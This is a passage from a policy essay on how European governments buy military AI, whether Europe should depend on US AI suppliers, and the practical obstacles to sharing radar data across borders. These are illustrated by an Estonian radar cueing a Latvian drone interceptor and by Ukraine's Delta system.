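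They want buyers to ask whether a task needs AI, to be able to test suppliers' claims independently, and to make clear who is responsible for each decision. Governments should also publish what they expect, including acceptable error rates and the tests a product must pass. A small company could then design its product to meet those requirements from the start.

This is persuasive, but Goussac and Boulanin give no example of a purchase that became both faster and more responsible. They admit that it is hard to tell how governments are applying their principles in the new, faster processes. Ukraine, which many governments want to copy, is a difficult case for their argument. Products on Brave1 reportedly go through a legal and ethical review, but few details are public, and the digital ministry has said it does not plan to regulate military AI.

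The conflict with CEPA's position is mostly about testing. If a supplier updates its swarm software every few weeks, fully reviewing each version would stop the updates, but with no review the buyer would have to trust the supplier. A sensible compromise would be to repeat the full review only when an update changes what the system may attack or how much it does without human involvement, and to run shorter standard tests on other updates.

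The 2018 study that Kepe co-wrote gives this position some indirect support. It lists the lack of settled norms and technical standards among the obstacles to developing AI in Europe, which suggests that clear rules could help companies, as Goussac and Boulanin also believe.

ICDS is more worried about who supplies the AI. European allies assumed that American policy, and the AI-enabled weapons they bought from the US, would comply with principles the alliance had agreed. ICDS (2026) argues that Washington has since put speed and competition with China ahead of many of those principles. It wants Europeans to be able to use military AI without the US, especially the advanced models that could coordinate operations across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. Europe would need an entire AI industry of its own to do this.

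The strongest reason for this is that a dependent country has little choice in a crisis. If an American company or government withdrew a model or changed its terms of use, a European headquarters built around it could not replace it in a week. Loss, Prochwicz-Jazowska and Puglierin (2026) make the same case for defence as a whole in *Making defence European again*. They want Europe to be able to defend itself with less American help, and "without America if it comes to that".

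The main objection to a European AI model is its cost. Kepe and colleagues reported in 2018 that the European Defence Agency's 27 members together spent €8.8 billion a year on defence research and development, while Amazon alone spent €14.2 billion on research. European governments and American companies both spend more now. A ministry that pays for a European model also has less money for drones and for connecting the systems it already has.

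Dependence is more serious in some areas than in others. Europe could probably become independent in drone software first. The software that keeps a drone's camera pointed at a truck is small, and European companies such as Helsing already sell systems for coordinating drones. Replacing the largest models will take much longer, so in the meantime governments could at least insist on contracts and interfaces that let them swap one model for another.

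Both of Kepe's studies anticipated part of the problem. The 2018 study listed AI and autonomous systems among the technologies for which Europe relied on outside suppliers. The vehicle study noted growing uncertainty about whether Europeans could count on allies outside Europe. But neither study recommended doing without the US. The vehicle study's warning about dependence would also apply to a European AI industry, since most countries would rely on a model built in another country.

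Kepe's own view on all four questions is unknown, because her 2020 essay does not discuss how Europe should buy equipment.

### An Estonian radar and a Latvian interceptor

If an Estonian radar near the border picks up a small aircraft flying south, and the nearest interceptor is a BLAZE on the Latvian side, the Latvian crew needs the radar's information to intercept the aircraft.

The Latvian computer must first be able to read the Estonian data. A useful message gives the target's position, height, speed and course, along with the time and accuracy of the measurement. NATO forces already have a standard format for this in Link 16, the radio network that connects many of their fighter jets and air-defence units. Cheaper radars and interceptors may use their manufacturers' own formats, in which case someone has to write software to translate between them. The 2018 study warned that companies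 were setting their own standards for AI and sensors because there were no common ones.

A readable message can still arrive too late. An attack drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour covers 50 metres a second, so a position that is ten seconds old is wrong by half a kilometre. BLAZE has to start close enough to the target for its cameras to find it.

The data also needs a secure network with encryption keys that work on both sides of the border, and a backup in case of jamming. Estonia has to agree to release the data, which it might hesitate to do because a precise track reveals what its radar can see. Then someone must decide whether the aircraft is hostile. After the row over the stray Ukrainian drones, no operator in Riga will want to rely on a label from abroad without knowing why it was applied.

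The crew must also follow Latvian rules on using force in peacetime, including who can authorise a shot over a town. If the drone turns back north, the interceptor may have to explode over Estonia, where Estonian rules apply. The two governments would need to agree in advance whether the interceptor may cross the border and who pays for damage on the ground.

Ukraine's Delta system began as a shared map of the battlefield and now also handles targeting and planning. It exchanges data with millions of users, systems and sensors, and people normally open it in a web browser. According to RUSI, most of it runs in very large data centres outside Ukraine, with some applications and data kept closer to the troops for faster response. A soldier doesn't need a special terminal to see what another unit has found, but does need a fairly reliable connection.

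RUSI thinks it is more important for NATO and Britain to copy how Delta brings data together than to copy any single application. It recommends a flexible software layer to connect different systems, and a strong authority to make people implement it. Britain could try this early with the "digital targeting web" it plans to have by 2027, which would cut the time between finding a target and striking it from hours to minutes.

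The technology should transfer to NATO more easily than the authority to order data sharing. Ukraine can order its forces to share data because it has one government, one chain of command and one set of laws, but none of NATO's 32 members can order another to release a radar track. Delta's hosting may also be a problem for ICDS's plan, since American companies run most data centres of that size. A European version built the same way could leave Europeans relying on the US for the computers even if they had written all the software.

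Allied air-defence doctrine would have to change before the Latvian crew could make much use of the Estonian radar. It could set a maximum age and a minimum accuracy for a track from another country, much as Fink and Westlake propose for intelligence. It could let a named commander approve certain targets in advance, such as an uncrewed aircraft over open country, and require a new decision for a target over a city. It should also state who is responsible if Estonia misidentifies an aircraft and Latvia shoots it down.

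Crews also need a plan for losing the network. The 2018 study recommended investing in "reversionary modes", older or simpler ways of working that forces can fall back on. Here the Latvians might use their own radar and a telephone line to the Estonian headquarters, and they would have to practise doing so.

In an exercise, the two countries could find their slowest step by recording when the radar detects the target, when the data reaches Latvia, when someone identifies the aircraft and when the operator receives permission. If the data crosses the border in two seconds but permission takes ten minutes, a faster drone or a better AI model will make little difference.
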